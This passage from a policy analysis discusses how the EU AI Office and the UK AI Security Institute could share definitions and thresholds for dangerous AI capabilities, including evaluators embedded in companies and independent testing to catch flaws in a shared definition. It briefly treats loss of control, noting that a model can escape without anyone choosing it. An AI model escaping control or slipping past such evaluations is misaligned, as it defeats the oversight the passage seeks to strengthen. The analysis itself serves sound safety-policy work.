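Companies may also prefer to wait for an American standard. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported the idea of a US standards body. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reported in July that the US government faced a deadline to set rules. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company could cite the accord as a reason not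 to accept European definitions. But the auditors will need something to audit against, and they could use a definition published by the AI Office and AISI.

The two bodies can reduce the political risk by agreeing on measurements and leaving penalties out of the document. They could also develop the definitions through the international measurement network, which includes the US. American officials could then shape the text, but also delay it.

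### British reluctance and the November summit

The UK has been reluctant to regulate AI, and its government would find it awkward to adopt the text of an EU code when it has not passed its own AI law. The joint statement from the EU-UK summit on 20 November 2026 supports cooperation on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy" (quoted in ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

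However, the same statement limits British autonomy by committing the UK to outcomes consistent with EU measures wherever the two sides agree to cooperate on a particular supply chain, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. British ministers can evidently accept alignment in a narrow field with a clear security purpose. A technical definition of severe cyber capability would be a smaller commitment, since AISI could use it without a change to British law.

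The summit, only the second between the EU and the UK, also produced the most promising opening for talks between the AI Office and AISI. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), the two sides commit to a Digital Partnership in areas that "could cover" AI, including its security and safety. The commitment is in paragraph 54, which techUK quotes and which mentions neither AISI nor the AI Office. The two sides intend to launch the partnership early in 2027, but its structure is still undecided.

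The UK has made more specific promises to smaller partners. Its October agreement with Canada covers regular exchanges on evaluation methods and work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of security practices. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a meeting on 12 November, provides for AISI and its Norwegian counterpart to share best practice on testing. The EU and the UK could copy the Canadian wording into their Digital Partnership and add a list of terms to define.

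A trade dispute could hinder harmonisation. techUK, which represents British technology companies, claims that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could wipe out nearly half of the UK's projected economic growth over five years. techUK has an interest in the outcome, but the anger behind its estimate is real. Negotiators would benefit from keeping safety tests separate from arguments about public contracts.

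Both sides also want a wider agreement. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for international collaboration on testing frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and one of his four guardrails is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

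These plans could give British ministers a reason to adopt common definitions that do not look like EU law. They could also become an excuse to delay a modest agreement between two bodies until twenty governments agree on something more ambitious.

### Hungary's proposal for evaluators inside companies

In October 2026, Hungary circulated a paper that could change how much the AI Office needs AISI. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție en cazul incidentelor grave*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage, describes a team of independent evaluators who would be vetted in advance and have security clearance. It also describes a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, the paper would require frontier companies to have evaluators inside them. Martino Lena calls the evaluators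 EU safety teams, while the other accounts call them independent or external, so it is unclear who would employ them.

Evaluators inside a company could solve the timing problem, because they would see Kestrel months before its Model Report was due. Their clearance might also give the EU access to some classified results. But companies might become more guarded if the evaluators worked for an authority that could fine them. The AI Office can already appoint experts to evaluate a model, but a permanent presence would probably need new legislation. It would also need at least tacit American consent, since most of the companies' offices are in the US.

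Some companies may accept a version of the idea anyway. Anthropic committed in September to embedded third-party evaluators, days after releasing Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI prior access, as Martino Lena points out. If these evaluators used the shared protocol, the AI Office and AISI could both rely on their measurements, and the company would not have to host two teams.

In a letter sent before the first European Council meeting on AI, Finland and Estonia made a related request for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models. This capacity would make harmonisation safer because the AI Office could check AISI's results, though the request might look like a rejection of British help.

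### The weakest acceptable level

Even if the two bodies overcame these obstacles, a shared threshold might do harm. If every party has to agree, the most reluctant one can hold out for a lax threshold. Companies with stricter limits might then relax them, since they could still claim to meet the official standard.

The EU's AI rules face considerable industry pressure. In July 2025, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's implementation, according to Chatham House. Meta complained that the Code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe. AISI and the AI Office do not sell models, but they still have reason to heed companies' objections, because AISI needs their cooperation and the Office wants them to keep signing the Code.

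The usual reply is that a common floor leaves companies free to be stricter. Whether they would be stricter in practice is uncertain, so it is worth considering what happens if they are not. Suppose four providers add cyber safeguards at different success rates, and the two bodies set a floor at four successes in ten:

| Provider | Own threshold, out of ten | If the strict providers keep their thresholds | If every provider moves to the floor |
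|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Criminals can choose the model with the weakest protection, so the laxest threshold matters most for cyber attacks. The floor lowers that threshold from nine to four, even if W and X relax theirs. This makes everyone safer in this example, as long as the four models are about equally easy to obtain.

Loss of control is different because a model can escape without anyone choosing it. If the providers set similar thresholds for that risk, W and X would make their models more dangerous by relaxing their thresholds, and the improvement at Y and Z might not make up for it. A floor for loss of control therefore needs a rule against backsliding. The Code already requires a provider to explain any change to its framework in a changelog, and the AI Office could announce that citing the floor is not an adequate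 explanation.

No such rule would make a floor of nine useful. The floor would change nothing except that Z could claim official approval. If the two bodies could agree only on a threshold that every provider already met, they would do better to publish the test without a threshold.

### Immature science in a legal text

A regulator that adopts a threshold has to apply it consistently, even if researchers have lost confidence in it. This is a serious concern because the science is young. AISI told Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. No model had beaten AISI's 32-step practice network, but within about five months the network was nearly useless for comparing the best models. Martino Lena considers it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards, and suggests that such standards may be the wrong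 target when the technology moves so fast.

Giving each definition a version number and an expiry date would deal with much of this. The AI Office would judge a release by the version in force on its release date, so the provider would know which rule applied. The two bodies could then replace a test that no longer worked without changing how earlier releases were judged.

If the definition expired before the AI Office and AISI agreed on a successor, a company could delay the talks and then release its model while no threshold applied. The old version should therefore remain in force as a minimum until a new one replaces it. The two bodies would also have to publish updates together. Otherwise they could again be working from different definitions, with AISI using version 4 while the Office was still enforcing version 3.

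Dated versions cannot help where no good measurement exists. For biological weapons and manipulation, Martino Lena's objection is persuasive, and it would be better to standardise the evidence and the record of each company's judgements than to invent a number. For cyber attacks, a flawed test that will soon be outdated still seems better than four companies' incompatible definitions.

### One error in every test

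If the EU and UK authorities adopt the same definition, a flaw in it could lead both to clear the same dangerous model. Disagreement would at least give them a chance to notice the mistake. CEPA fears the opposite problem, a patchwork of competing evaluation regimes, but also reports Bradley's doubt that any single evaluator could set global standards.

One safeguard is for each body to test models independently against the shared definition. If each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it 1% of the time. That would rise to 10% if both relied on a single test run by AISI.

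Separate tests of the same definition fall in between. Suppose half of the 10% comes from a 5% chance that the definition overlooks the danger altogether. When it does not, each team would still have a 5.3% chance of making its own mistake. Overall, both teams would miss the model about 5.3% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053²). The second test would nearly halve the risk of missing the model, but almost all of the remaining risk would come from the definition.

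More teams running the same test would hardly reduce that remainder, so AISI and the AI Office would need tests that do not follow the shared definition. The Code already requires providers to include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour rather than following a fixed list of tasks. The two bodies could each reserve part of their testing time for this, choose their own methods and compare findings only afterwards. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly suggest that the two bodies might keep exploratory research on future trends separate.

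This would cost money and sometimes produce awkward results. If Kestrel passed the shared test but failed one that AISI had devised on its own, the provider could fairly complain that it had met the agreed standard. The AI Office should not fine the provider for that failure, but it could ask for an explanation, and the two bodies could add the new test to the next version of the definition.
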